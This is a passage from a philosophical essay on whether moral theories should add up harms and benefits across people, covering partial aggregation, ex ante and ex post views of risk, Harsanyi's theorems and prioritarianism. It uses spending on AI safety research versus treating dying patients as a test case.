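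Scanlon illustrates this with an accident at a television station, in a passage that Bertram (2006) quotes in *Philosophers and the World Cup*. Electrical equipment has fallen on a worker named Jones, who is receiving extremely painful shocks. To free him, we would have to interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes, and the match has an hour to run. Scanlon thinks we should rescue Jones at once, however many people are watching, because no single viewer has a complaint that compares with his. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) still finds it appealing to base morality on what we can justify to others, but writes that developing a specific theory from this idea may well have been a mistake.

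The strictest rule, full non-aggregation, is to compare complaints only in pairs and always satisfy the strongest. It gives the answer Scanlon wants for Jones, but it also requires us to save one person from death rather than any number of people from paralysis. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, proposed a form of partial aggregation to avoid this. On his principle, a person's complaint is stronger the more they stand to gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. A complaint is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest complaint on the other side. We then satisfy the side whose relevant complaints have the largest sum.

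Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, argues that a weaker claim counts against a stronger one only if the person who has it may put it ahead of a stranger's stronger claim. Suppose you could use your only medicine either to avoid becoming paraplegic or to cure a stranger's fatal illness. Curing the stranger would be admirable, but you may save yourself from paraplegia. You may not let the stranger die to avoid a headache. On this view, enough cases of paraplegia can outweigh one death, but no number of headaches can.

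This pattern seems popular. Voorhoeve reports an online survey of 532 people, mainly philosophy students and subscribers to a philosophy mailing list. It asked whether preventing some number of cases of paraplegia, or of mild headaches, should take priority over saving a young adult's life.

| Could enough cases outweigh one death? | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Paraplegia yes, headaches no | 63.9% |
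| Neither | 31.2% |
| Both | 4.1% |
| Headaches yes, paraplegia no | 0.8% |

Voorhoeve warns that the sample probably isn't representative even of philosophers. But only 4.1% gave the utilitarian answer. Standard prioritarians, who think a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, would give the same answer. Giving extra weight to the worst off raises the number of headaches needed to outweigh a death, but some number would still be enough.

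Mann (2026) defends partial aggregation of this kind, calling it the Relevance View. The view's main difficulty is consistency, and Mann responds to Patrick Tomlin's argument that it violates plausible consistency constraints. For example, suppose a death counts for 100, a lost hand for 20 and a broken finger for 2, and a complaint is relevant if it is at least a tenth as strong as the strongest one against it. Preventing a thousand broken fingers then beats saving ten hands, by 2,000 to 200. Now suppose each option would also save one person's life. The fingers no longer count, because 2 is less than a tenth of 100, so saving the hands wins by 300 to 100. Adding the same benefit to both options has reversed the answer. Voorhoeve's paper avoids such cases by considering only choices in which the complaints for an option are either all relevant or all irrelevant. It also considers only choices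 without risk, so anyone who applies the principle to AI safety has to extend it.

### What is best and what we ought to do

Someone who opposes aggregation might say that no number of headaches is worse than a death, which is a claim about which outcome is better. Or they might accept that enough headaches would be worse but still say that we ought to prevent the death, which is a claim about what we should do.

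Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, relies on the second. In one of her examples, a driverless train is heading for an unconscious man, and a bystander can stop it only by making all the passengers late. With enough passengers, it might be *better* overall to let the train run on, but Curran thinks doing so would be wrong however many passengers there were.

Curran can accept Greaves and MacAskill's estimates for the sake of argument, so longtermists can't answer her by showing again how much good AI safety would do. The non-identity problem supports the conclusion that we have no duty to do what is best, which still allows a donor to choose AI safety. Curran argues for the stronger conclusion that choosing it can be *impermissible* when other people have much stronger complaints. She sets non-identity aside and assumes that future people have the same claims on us as anyone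 else.

### Judging a risk beforehand or afterwards

When the effects of a choice are uncertain, we can measure complaints in two ways. Ex ante, each person's complaint depends on how the choice changes that person's prospects. Ex post, we look at how people would fare in each possible outcome, and discount a complaint if the outcome is unlikely. This second way takes into account the chance that *someone* will be harmed, whoever it turns out to be.

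In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, a chapter in the volume edited by Greaves and colleagues, Curran gives an example where the ex ante and ex post approaches conflict. One person in a population of a million will die of a disease, but nobody knows who. A pill would prevent the death but give everyone nausea, which each person would find worse than a one in a million risk of death. Ex ante, a million people have a complaint against the pill and nobody has a complaint against going without it. Ex post, one person has a complaint of certain death, which outweighs any complaint of nausea. An ex post theorist who doesn't aggregate would therefore give everyone the pill. This violates a version of the Pareto principle that forbids choosing an option that makes everyone's prospects worse.

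Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, prefers the ex ante approach and supports it with a case from the philosopher Johann Frick. A million children will die unless they all receive one of two vaccines. The first works for 99% of them, but nobody can predict which 10,000 it will fail. The second protects everyone except 10,000 children with a known gene, whom it will kill. Either way 10,000 children die, so a view based only on outcomes gives no reason to prefer either vaccine. The first seems clearly better, and the ex ante approach can explain why. The first vaccine exposes every child to a 1% risk of death, while the second is certain to kill particular children.

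But the ex ante approach has implausible results too. In another case from Curran's chapter, 100 million people each have a 0.005% risk of developing a fatal disease. We can either give them all a pill that removes the risk or cure one man who already has the disease. The pill would save about 5,000 lives. Without aggregation, an ex ante theorist must still cure the one man, because nobody else has a complaint close to his. Suikkanen proposes a contractualism that considers both the harms people actually suffer and the risks they have to live with.

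### Ten patients or a country of 100 million

We can combine the two approaches to risk with full non-aggregation or partial aggregation, which gives four views. Curran argues that all four conflict with much longtermist spending. She uses the example of a philanthropist who can pay for one of two things:

- **Treatment:** ten patients will certainly die without it and will almost certainly survive with it.
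- **AI safety research:** a country of 100 million people has a one in a million risk that AI will cause a catastrophe that kills them all. The money would halve this risk to five in ten million.

| | Treatment | AI safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved in expectation | Almost 10 | 50 |
| Fall in each person's chance of death | Almost 100 percentage points | 1 in 2 million |
| Chance that the money saves anyone | Almost certain | 1 in 2 million |
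| Lives saved if it does | 10 | 100 million |

Anyone who maximises expected lives saved will choose AI safety, which saves 50 lives in expectation, over treating the patients, which saves 10. The ex ante view without aggregation just as clearly favours treating the patients, because each of them will certainly die without treatment, while spending the money on AI safety would at most lower a tiny risk for each citizen.

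On the ex ante view with partial aggregation, the answer depends on whether the citizens' complaints are relevant. If they are, their sum is equivalent to 50 deaths, and the view favors AI safety. Curran argues that they aren't, using what she calls the sacrifice test, which she adapts from Voorhoeve. Under this test, one complaint is relevant to another only if a person could permissibly refuse to bear the first harm to save someone else from the second.

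Curran imagines a man, Harry, who sees a child choking on the other side of a road. Nobody else can help. Visibility is poor, so if Harry crosses, there is a very small risk that a car will hit and kill him. Most people think he ought to cross. Curran concludes that if one person may not put such a small risk ahead of another's life, complaints about risks like this are not relevant to a complaint of near-certain death, just as complaints about headaches are not. She notes that people may react differently to a more abstract choice, such as entering a lottery with a tiny chance of death to save someone, but she gives more weight to our judgements about everyday risks.

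The separateness of persons supports the same conclusion. No single person bears the sum of 100 million small risks, so no one has the combined complaint.

### All together or not at all

A longtermist might seem to do better on the ex post approach. The research lowers the expected number of deaths in the country from 100 to 50, which seems to leave 50 complaints of death against the patients' ten. Even contractualists, who refuse to add up complaints, usually allow us to save the greater number when the complaints are equally strong.

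Curran accepts this reasoning if the risks are *independent*, so that each citizen might die while the others live. In that case, about 100 people would die without the research, and the money would almost certainly save dozens of them. But an AI catastrophe would kill everyone in the country or nobody, so no possible outcome has 50 or 100 deaths. Instead, 100 million people each have a possible complaint of death, which we must discount by 99.99995% because the money is so unlikely to make a difference. When we compare complaints one at a time, these are far too weak to outweigh the patients' complaints, which we hardly discount at all.

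Moreno illustrates the same distinction with smaller numbers. In one case, a thousand people are on a ship that may sink, and you can lower the chance that it sinks by 0.1 percentage points. In the other, a thousand people have a disease, and you can give them a medicine that lowers each person's chance of dying by the same amount, independently of the others. Both actions save one person in expectation, but helping the ship has only a 0.1% chance of saving anyone, while the medicine has a 63% chance of saving at least one person.

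For the remaining view, ex post with partial aggregation, Curran considers what the philanthropist could say to the patients. If the risks were independent, he could tell them that saving them would mean letting about 50 other people die. He can't say this about an AI catastrophe, because he is almost certain that nobody else will die if he pays for the treatment. Curran argues that it would be disrespectful to let such heavily discounted complaints outweigh the patients' lives. The sacrifice test gives the same result, since it would be wrong for me to let someone die because helping would add one in two million to the chance of an outcome in which I die.

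She argues that expected value is useful only when it shows what is likely to happen, and so what reasons we can give to the people who lose out. The research institute Rethink Priorities raises a similar challenge about real charities, asking what we could say to a desperately poor person who may die because we moved money from the Against Malaria Foundation to reducing existential risk.

If Curran is right, a larger population doesn't help the longtermist case. With eight billion people in the country, the research would save 4,000 lives in expectation, but each person's complaint would be as weak as before. The same is true if we add 10²⁴ future people. Under all four views, Greaves and MacAskill can't multiply the tiny change in probability by the number of people.

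Bednets, however, complicate the comparison. Suppose $4,000 buys nets for 800 people and saves one of them. Each person's chance of death falls by only about 1 in 800. These chances are largely independent, so a big distribution of nets will almost certainly save lives, and an ex post theorist can support it. A strict ex ante theorist would have to prefer curing one dying patient, even if the cure cost as much as thousands of nets. The ex ante views therefore count against much ordinary aid as well as longtermism.

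### Two objections

One objection is that Curran's example starts with a tiny risk, while longtermists worry about risks that may be large. She replies that what matters is how much we can *reduce* the risk. If the chance of catastrophe were 10% and the money lowered it to 9.99995%, each person's risk would still fall by only one in two million. She thinks long-term projects achieve such small reductions mainly because we can't control the far future with any confidence.

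Curran allows two exceptions. Her argument doesn't apply to actions that affect the future quite reliably, such as leaving money in a trust. And if a large risk means future people can expect to be badly off, we might give their complaints extra weight, as prioritarians would. The reply also leaves room for projects that reduce a large risk by a lot, which matters if AI puts everyone now alive in serious danger.

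The other objection is that Curran discounts each complaint for probability before asking whether it is relevant, when we could instead judge relevance first. A citizen's death is relevant to a patient's death, so all 100 million complaints would count. After discounting, they would be equivalent to 50 deaths against ten, and partial aggregation would favour AI safety.

Curran answers with the example of a new flight path over a remote island where one person lives. The path would shorten a great many flights but carry a tiny risk of a plane falling on the islander. Most of us would allow it. But if we judged relevance before discounting harms by their probability, we would compare a passenger's lost time with a death and find the lost time irrelevant. Nothing would then count against the islander's complaint, however small the risk, and we could never expose anyone to any risk of death for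 the sake of convenience.

This is a good reply to the proposal as it stands, but it would not work against a mixed rule on which a complaint counts if it is relevant either before or after discounting. The passengers' complaints would count because lost time is comparable to a minute risk of death, and the citizens' would count because death is comparable to death. A supporter of this rule would have to reject the sacrifice test, since Harry's small risk is also a risk of death, but he ought to cross the road. So Curran's case against the fourth view depends more on that test and her claim about disrespect than on the flight path example.

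Her comparison with the late train is also open to question, because the passengers can lose only some time, whereas any citizen could die. Someone might reasonably think that a small chance of death is a different kind of complaint from a certainty of being late, even if neither complaint, made by one person, is strong enough to outweigh a dying patient's.

### Volcanoes and evacuation plans

Curran's argument seems to rule out much more than longtermism. In her chapter she describes a city of ten million people beneath a volcano that has a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing them all. An engineering project would protect them, but the same money could instead cure Donald, who is dying in another city. The project would save 5,000 lives in expectation. Most people think a government should pay for it, but the contractualist reasoning favours Donald, because the eruption would again kill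 everyone or nobody.

Curran offers contractualists two defences. The first is to judge a whole programme of projects instead of each one separately. If a government protects many places from separate disasters, it can expect to save a city sooner or later. If each project has a 0.05% chance of success, about 6,000 independent projects would give a 95% chance of at least one success, but if each has a one in two million chance, it would take about six million. She therefore thinks the defence could work for natural disasters but is impractical for typical long-term projects.

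She points out two problems with this defence. First, a programme with a 70% chance of saving lives seems clearly worthwhile, but a complaint discounted by 30% is weaker than Donald's, so a strict contractualist would still have to choose him. Partial aggregation would help with this problem, because the discounted complaints are close enough in strength to Donald's to be added together. Second, the defence could justify a useless project just because it is part of a programme that is likely to save lives without it.

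The second way out depends on why a project is unlikely to save anyone. City and evacuation planning can reliably save lives if a volcano erupts, and the only real doubt is whether it will. Over a long enough period, an eruption becomes likely, and so does the benefit. With long-term projects, the doubt is whether they do anything at all, and this doubt doesn't shrink as we look further ahead.

That distinction would still allow some work on AI. If researchers had a safeguard that worked reliably whenever a dangerous system appeared, contractualists could fund it on the same grounds as an evacuation plan. They couldn't fund research with a one in two million chance of finding such a safeguard.

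Curran suggests that a contractualist could also help the far future through projects with fairly certain benefits, such as funding research or literacy to bring progress forward. But five years of extra progress might improve each later person's life only slightly, and the much larger benefits that we can provide today would take priority. A contractualist who judges ex post can ignore anyone who promises an astronomical reward at tiny odds. Curran counts this as an advantage, though she concedes that giving up most efforts to help future people may be too large a loss to accept.

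### Heikkinen's and Moreno's versions

Unlike Curran's argument, Heikkinen's first example doesn't depend on our poor control over the future. Lisa must spend a $1 million bequest on medical treatment in the United States. She can save one person's life now or set up a foundation that will reliably treat minor ailments for hundreds of years, helping at least a million people. Under both forms of anti-aggregation, she should save the life, while strong longtermism seems to favour the foundation. Greaves and MacAskill's 2021 paper deals mainly with donors who can support any cause, so Lisa's choice may fall outside it, as Heikkinen acknowledges. The example still shows that better forecasting wouldn't end the conflict.

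Heikkinen thinks human survival may resemble the case of Lisa's foundation. If coming into existence benefits a person at all, the benefit is plausibly smaller than that of escaping extreme poverty. Preventing extinction would then give a moderate benefit to a vast number of people. On an anti-aggregative view, the poor would have stronger complaints than those people, even if we were certain we could prevent extinction.

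The second example is closer to Curran's. Sarah can give $1 million to GiveDirectly, which would send cash to about a thousand extremely poor households, or to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where the money would have a very small chance of greatly improving the lives of an enormous number of future people. Heikkinen judges the complaints ex ante and concludes that Sarah should choose GiveDirectly.

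But Frick believes that the strongest individual complaint is only one of the things that make an act right, since otherwise we would have to sacrifice any number of unidentified people to save one whom we can identify. Heikkinen follows him, and so assumes that the AI donation has a higher expected value than GiveDirectly but not an *overwhelmingly* higher one. Greaves and MacAskill's estimates don't fit this assumption, since they give AI spending thousands of times the expected value of bednets even with the smallest future population. On a pluralist view like Frick's, a difference that large might still outweigh the strongest individual complaint, so the dispute would again be about whether the estimates are believable.

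Heikkinen also rejects the argument that very high stakes override other moral considerations. Suppose we could prevent every broken nail in the history of the universe by letting one person die. The total harm prevented might be immense, but an anti-aggregationist will say that no number of broken nails justifies letting that person die. High stakes seem decisive in familiar cases, such as lying to a murderer to save ten people, because each of the ten has more to lose than the murderer does.

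The same reasoning answers the example of the soldier. Partial aggregationists accept that small benefits can matter, but deny that they can outweigh a much larger loss to somebody else. A citizen may have good reason to vote even though one vote does very little for anyone, but not if voting means leaving a person to die.

Moreno starts from Taurek's more radical view that numbers don't count, which means we should look for the individuals with the strongest complaints. This at first seems to support the longtermists' conclusion. Most people who will ever live may live in the far future, so the worst-off person and the person we could help most are probably among them. But far-future people's complaints are very weak when judged ex ante, because we have so little chance of actually helping any one of them. Their complaints could still be strong ex post if the benefits were independent, since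 with enough people somebody would almost certainly receive one. But the benefits of preventing extinction or misaligned AI aren't independent, because either would affect all later generations together, like the passengers on the ship.

Moreno's tentative conclusion is less hostile to longtermism than Curran's. It favours the near to medium term, perhaps the next few centuries, because many more people will live then than live now and we can still influence their lives with some confidence. It also favours work on extinction risk if that work has a good enough chance of success. Moreno leaves open whether we should always act on the strongest complaint or hold a weighted lottery that gives weaker complaints some chance. Finding the strongest complaints across all of time may be at least as hard as working out which action has the best consequences.

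### Which belief should we give up?

Curran shows that anti-aggregation conflicts with support for much longtermist spending, but she doesn't present this as a refutation of longtermism. Someone who is sure that we may not aggregate should conclude that much of this spending is wrong, while someone more certain that we may spend money guarding against unlikely catastrophes should conclude that something is wrong with anti-aggregation.

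Heikkinen thinks longtermists should argue against anti-aggregative views rather than accommodate them, because accommodating them would rule out nearly every real longtermist project. Curran gives this response considerable support. She says her results may be further evidence that these views give too little weight to how much is at stake. Her results may also show that the views are unworkable in practice, since they seem to imply that ordinary precautions against natural disasters are wrong. On this reading, she writes, long-term projects are just a useful counterexample in a debate about aggregation, and her article isn't really about longtermism or the future.

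She herself still believes that a plausible moral theory can't require us to let the man on the track die, and that it must at least permit us to guard against catastrophes. But she suspects that no theory can consistently meet both conditions.

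## Is adding up welfare a way of respecting each person?

Utilitarians respond to Curran's problem by saying that a moral theory is mistaken if it doesn't add up people's welfare. They also deny that adding treats people as parts of one large being. But for a long time they offered little argument for the adding itself. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, point out that Mill, Sidgwick and Hare all argued for utilitarianism but took the summing for granted. In the 1950s, the economist John Harsanyi gave arguments for it that start from what is good for each individual.

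### Choosing without knowing who you will be

In one of these arguments, a rational person chooses from behind a veil of ignorance, with an equal chance of being anyone in the society and having that person's tastes. Harsanyi thought that making an impartial moral judgement means choosing this way.

The ten-person policy, under which one person gains 30 and nine lose 2 each, is a gamble from behind the veil. It offers a one in ten chance of welfare 40 and a nine in ten chance of welfare 8. The expected welfare is 4 + 7.2 = 11.2, compared with a certain 10 if nothing changes, so someone who maximises expected welfare will take the gamble. They will always prefer the option with the higher total, because expected welfare behind the veil is the total divided by the number of people.

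Rawls later used a veil of ignorance to reach a very different result. The people behind his veil cannot use probabilities, and they choose the option whose worst position is best, a rule called maximin. They would reject the policy because it lowers the worst position from 10 to 8. But they would also reject a policy that took a hundredth of a unit from one person and gave everyone else a thousand units, and it is hard to believe that anyone with an equal chance of being each person would do that.

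A critic can still object that the gamble is imaginary, because the nine who lose never had a one in ten chance of being the winner. Choosing from behind the veil treats ten separate lives as ten possible outcomes of one life, which is what Rawls accused utilitarians of doing. Harsanyi's other main argument avoids this difficulty because it doesn't require anyone to imagine being someone else.

### The aggregation theorem

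That argument relies on expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk. It ranks prospects by giving each possible outcome a number, called its utility, multiplying by the outcome's probability and adding up the results. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out three premises for a fixed population:

1. The ranking of prospects by how good they are for each person obeys expected utility theory.
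2. The ranking of prospects by how good they are overall obeys it too.
3. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

Harsanyi proved that if these assumptions are true, we can assign utilities to each person's outcomes so that one prospect is better overall exactly when its sum of expected utilities is higher. If we also assume that swapping two people's positions makes no difference, everyone's utility counts on the same scale.

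None of the premises mentions adding across people, so it may seem mysterious that the conclusion does. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain it with two people, Ann and Bob, and a coin. In the first lottery, both get a benefit on heads and neither does on tails. In the second, Ann gets hers on heads and Bob gets his on tails. Each of them has a 50% chance either way, so by the third premise the lotteries are equally good. The second premise then lets us write this as an equation:

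½ × value(both) + ½ × value(neither) = ½ × value(Ann only) + ½ × value(Bob only)

If we set the value at zero when neither Ann nor Bob benefits, the value when both benefit is the value of Ann's benefit plus the value of Bob's.

Someone who cares about equality can object at the first step. Ann and Bob are sure to end up equal in the first lottery and unequal in the second, so perhaps the first is better even though each has the same prospects in both. Greaves notes that anyone who values equality between people for its own sake has a principled reason to reject the third premise. The second premise is also open to doubt. If it is equally good for Ann or Bob to get the only dose of a medicine, expected utility theory implies that tossing a coin for it is no better than giving it to Ann. Taurek would presumably disagree, since he would toss a coin to decide between saving one person and saving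 five.

Amartya Sen raised a different objection, that Harsanyi's utility numbers represent how good gambles are for people and may not measure welfare. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their welfare. All three premises can still hold, but we would then be adding up square roots of welfare. It would be better for two people to have 5 units each than for one to have 10 and the other nothing, although total welfare is the same. To get from the theorem to total welfare, a utilitarian must also assume that an even chance of doubling your welfare or losing all of it is exactly as good for you as keeping what you have. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk admit that this seems implausible at first.

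Greaves defends Harsanyi by questioning whether 'welfare' had a precise scale to begin with. We can tell which of two boxes is bigger by seeing which fits through a door, but 'twice the size' could mean twice the side length or twice the volume. If 'one life going twice as well as another' is similarly vague, Harsanyi was entitled to make it precise by using gambles to measure welfare. This defence is reasonable, but it means that total welfare is the right thing to maximise partly because of how we have decided to measure it.

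The theorem assumes a fixed population, which limits its support for longtermism. When every outcome contains the same people, the outcome with the highest total welfare also has the highest average, so the theorem can't support the total view over the average view or show that adding happy people makes the world better. It also doesn't directly cover most policies for the far future, since they change who is born.

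### From headaches to lives

Harsanyi's premises are abstract, and someone who is sure that no number of headaches outweighs a life may reject one of them. In *Comparing Harms*, Norcross (1997) tries to show that this person already holds beliefs that lead to the opposite conclusion.

Norcross starts with one death, which seems less bad than some very large number of severe mutilations. Those seem less bad than a much larger number of slightly milder injuries, and so on through broken ankles and sprained ankles to mild headaches. If "less bad than" is transitive (if A is less bad than B, and B than C, then A is less bad than C), one death is less bad than some vast number of mild headaches.

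Anyone who rejects the conclusion but accepts transitivity must hold that some harm in the chain outweighs any number of slightly milder ones. Death is the most likely candidate, but Norcross doubts that anyone who considers it seriously can think one death is worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe.

Giving up transitivity also has a drawback. Norcross imagines a driver who can send a runaway trolley down one of three tracks, causing one death, a million broken legs or ten billion mild headaches. If the death is less bad than the broken legs, the broken legs are less bad than the headaches, and the headaches are less bad than the death, then whichever track the driver chooses, another would have been better.

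Norcross also argues that we already trade lives for convenience. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour would save many lives in the United States, yet most people don't think the country is obliged to have one. He says it can't matter that nobody knows who the victims are. If a governor used a hydrogen bomb to kill the few survivors of a disaster in New York, the act would be no better because the bomb made it impossible to find out who they were.

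This comparison is less damaging than it looks. Most people who face the extra risk also drive, and each of them may reasonably prefer a shorter journey to a tiny increase in safety. Someone who judges each person's complaint by the risks and benefits that person faces before anyone knows who will be hurt can therefore accept faster roads without adding up different people's gains and losses.

In *Great harms from small benefits grow*, Norcross (1998) uses risk to argue that one death is better than five million headaches. His first step is that it is better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one in a million risk of dying, since we would then expect five deaths. His second is that it is better for five million people to run that risk than for all of them to have a headache for a day. An ex ante critic will reject the first step, because none of the five million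 has a complaint close to that of the person who dies. An ex post critic who accepts the first step has to resist the second, as in Curran's example of the pill that causes nausea. Carlson (2008), in *Aggregating harms*, argues that Norcross's main case for killing to avoid headaches relies on a false assumption, and doubts the analogy offered to make it more acceptable.

Norcross is mainly addressing consequentialists. Curran could accept every step in the chain, since it concerns which outcome is worse, and still deny that we may let someone die to prevent headaches.

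### When we combine separate choices

Horton's arguments are harder for Curran's side to avoid because they concern what we ought to do. *Always Aggregate* (Horton 2018) presents partial aggregationists with a dilemma, which *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* (Hart 2024) explains using hospital wards. The example ranks four harms from worst to mildest: death, paraplegia, losing a limb and losing a finger. Two cases of one harm weigh as much as one case of the next worse harm, and a harm counts against another only if it is at most two levels milder. Lost limbs therefore count against a death, but lost fingers don't.

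A hospital must choose between treating ward A, where one man is dying, and ward B, where five people will each lose a limb without treatment. Four lost limbs count as much as one death, so it should treat ward B. It must also choose between treating ward C, where a hundred people face paraplegia, and ward D, where a thousand people will each lose a finger without treatment. Four lost fingers count as much as one case of paraplegia, so it should treat ward D.

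Now the hospital merges A with C and B with D. If the dying man had faced only the thousand people in ward D, his claim would have won, because fingers don't count against a life. Adding a hundred cases of paraplegia to his side and only five lost limbs to the other surely can't make his side lose. So the hospital should choose A and C together, even though it should have turned down each of them separately.

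Adding up every harm avoids this result. If a finger counts for 1, a limb for 2, paraplegia for 4 and death for 8, then B and D together win by 1,010 to 408, and each also wins its separate comparison.

Hart accepts that every form of partial aggregation will sometimes reverse its recommendations in this way, but denies that this is a decisive objection. Hart argues that claims interact, since a person's lost finger may deserve weight in one choice and none when somebody else's life is at stake. Similarly, a football team can have the weaker player in every position and still win because its players work well together. Partial aggregationists already believed that claims interact, so the reversals shouldn't surprise them. But the reply gives people outside the debate little reason to believe this.

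In *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, Horton (2020) raises a related problem about risk. You should cure a stranger's headache even if doing so has a minute chance of killing someone else, just as you may drive to a pharmacy for aspirin. Now suppose a corridor has an enormous number of buttons, each of which cures one headache and gives one other person a ticket in a lottery whose winner will die. Pressing any one button seems fine. But pressing them all cures an enormous number of headaches and makes one death certain, which partial aggregationists forbid.

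Wu, in *Aggregation and Reductio*, shows that the difficulty doesn't depend on risk. Suppose that 20 arms outweigh a life and 20 fingers outweigh an arm, but no number of fingers outweighs a life. You face three choices on three days:

| Day | Options | What partial aggregation favours |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 lives or 40 arms | 40 arms |
| Tuesday | 80 arms or 1,600 fingers | 1,600 fingers |
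| Wednesday | 3,200 fingers or 1 life | 1 life |

By Wednesday evening you have saved 1 life, 40 arms and 1,600 fingers. If you had chosen the other option each day, you would have saved twice as many of each.

Wu's defence is that we can't generally infer what to do in a series of choices from what we should do in each choice alone. Suppose you like coffee and tea about equally, and adding a dollar to either one wouldn't settle which you want. You may then choose tea over coffee plus a dollar on Monday, and coffee over tea plus a dollar on Tuesday. You end up with one of each, as you would have if you had made the opposite choice each day, but you are two dollars poorer. Each choice was permissible, but nobody would choose the combined result.

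This may keep partial aggregation from contradicting itself. An official who knows about all three days can plan to save the larger group, but three separate charities that each followed the view would together save half as many people of each kind as they could have. Curran's suggestion that governments judge whole programmes of disaster protection together raises the same question of which choices to group.

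### Does adding respect separate people?

Richard Chappell goes further in *Only Aggregationists Respect the Separateness of Persons* (2025), using the separateness of persons to argue against those who usually defend it. He starts from what a good person would want. If you want fudge or chocolate just to satisfy a single desire for something sweet, you may stop wanting one when you get the other. If you want a dessert and also a walk, you still want one just as much after getting the other. Chappell thinks we should care about people in this second way, with a separate desire for each person's welfare. Someone who does will prefer saving five people to saving one, because that satisfies more of those desires.

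Two imaginary characters, Amy and Jim, illustrate the difference. Amy wants each person to flourish, while Jim wants only to help whoever is worst off, so he stops caring about one person's suffering as soon as he finds somebody who is suffering more. Chappell finds it hard to see how anybody could think that Jim is the better person, or that he respects people as separate individuals more than Amy does.

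Chappell grants that a utilitarian could go wrong by wanting only a large total. Such a utilitarian would treat lives like banknotes, and would feel no more torn about which of two people to save than about whether to take a twenty-dollar bill or two tens. By contrast, when Amy can save only one of two people, she regrets losing the particular person she didn't save, and would have regretted losing the other if she had chosen differently.

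Critics can reply that Jim follows maximin, which few opponents of aggregation accept. On Voorhoeve's view, five deaths count for more than one, and each case of paraplegia adds to the reasons for preventing them. Even Scanlon lets numbers break ties, although Chappell replies that this doesn't go far enough. The charge does apply to partial aggregation when the harms are small, because people with headaches stop counting once a life is at stake.

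Curran can reply that wanting an outcome doesn't make it permissible to bring it about at another person's expense. A bystander may have a separate desire for each passenger on the late train to arrive on time, and still think that these desires couldn't justify letting the train run over a man. Chappell believes that ethics is most fundamentally about what we ought to want, so the two disagree about something more basic than aggregation.

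The phrase "separateness of persons" also has more than one meaning. It can mean that we should value people independently, or that trade-offs between people are harder to justify than trade-offs within one life. Chappell thinks only the first claim is obviously true. Rawls and Nozick meant something closer to the second, that one person's gain does not compensate another for their sacrifice. Amy could care deeply about each of the nine losers in the ten-person policy, and they would still get nothing in return for what they lose. Chappell shows that adding up welfare is compatible with caring about each person separately, which is an important point against critics who deny it. It is much less clear that *only* people who add up welfare can care about each person in this way.

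The argument also doesn't establish how much each person's gain should count. Amy weights everyone's welfare equally, but someone could have a separate desire for each person's welfare, add up those desires, and still care more about a benefit when it goes to someone badly off.

### Adding up with priority to the worse off

Prioritarians do this. They score an outcome by adding up a function *g* of each person's welfare:

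*g*(*w*₁) + *g*(*w*₂) + … + *g*(*w*ₙ)

The function is concave, so it rises with welfare, but more and more slowly. A unit of welfare therefore adds more to the score when it goes to someone with less.

Here is the ten-person policy again, scored with no weighting, with square roots and with natural logarithms:

| *g*(*w*) | Before: ten people at 10 | After: one at 40, nine at 8 | Losers needed to cancel the winner's gain |
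|---|---|---|---|
| *w* (plain total) | 100 | 112 | 15 |
| √*w* | 31.62 | 31.78 | about 9.5 |
| ln *w* | 23.03 | 22.40 | about 6.2 |

With square roots, the winner's rise from 10 to 40 adds 3.16 to the score, and each loser's fall from 10 to 8 subtracts 0.33. Nine losers subtract 3.00 in all, so the policy raises the score slightly, but with a tenth loser it would lower it. With logarithms, the winner adds 1.39 and the nine losers subtract 2.01, so the policy lowers the score.

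This concedes much to critics of totals. Total welfare can rise by 12% while the outcome gets worse, and a single figure for "humanity's benefit" would not show this. A prioritarian who sums the logarithms of each person's welfare still adds across people but sides with the nine who lose.

Prioritarianism still allows many small gains to outweigh a grave loss. Suppose one person's welfare falls from 10 to 1 so that many others can each rise from 10 to 10.01. On the plain total, the gains and the loss balance when 900 people benefit. Scoring welfare by its square root raises that number to about 1,370, and scoring it by its logarithm raises it to about 2,300. Stronger weighting would raise it further, but for any loss with a finite score, some number of tiny gains is enough. With logarithms, the number needed grows without limit as the worst-off person's welfare approaches zero, but logarithms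 can't score a life at or below zero, so a prioritarian who wants to count miserable lives needs another function. With billions of future people in the calculation, requiring 2,300 beneficiaries instead of 900 changes very little.

Harsanyi's theorem also points to a problem for prioritarians, who give extra weight to the worse off. Suppose ten people have 10 units of welfare each and could take a gamble together, with an even chance that all end up with 21 or all with nothing. If expected welfare is the right measure of each person's prospects, the gamble is better for everyone, because it gives each person an expected 10.5 units instead of 10. A prioritarian who takes the square root of each person's welfare in each outcome and then averages over the chances will reject it, since half of √21 is about 2.3 and √10 is about 3.2. This prioritarian has to either forbid something that is in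 everyone's interest beforehand or claim that such gambles are bad for the people who take them.

### Rights as limits

Many critics would accept adding up welfare but restrict what we may do to increase the total. On this view, people have rights that forbid certain acts even when those acts would lead to a better outcome. Norcross acknowledges that someone who believes in such restrictions could agree that a world with one more death and far fewer headaches is better, and still think it wrong to kill anyone to bring it about.

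*Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm* gives one reason for such limits. Keating argues that avoiding harm takes priority over providing benefits because serious injury prevents people from pursuing most of what they might want from life. The argument is based on autonomy rather than welfare. American safety law often reflects this priority by requiring more precaution than cost-benefit analysis would support.

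Two policies can produce the same total welfare even though only one violates people's rights. If the nine people lose 2 units each because the government raises a fair tax, it may have wronged nobody, but if they lose the same amount because it seizes their homes, the winner's 30 units don't excuse it.

But rights protect people mainly against what others do to them. The ten patients in Curran's AI case have no obvious right to the philanthropist's money, so he doesn't violate their rights by funding AI safety research. Greaves and MacAskill already allow that serious prohibitions can override benefits to the far future, so someone who believes in rights can accept most of what they recommend to donors. Rights bear more directly on companies that expose the public to danger for future benefits. But a right against every risk of death would forbid driving, so defenders of rights must say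 how large a risk people have to tolerate, and probably how much the activity benefits others.

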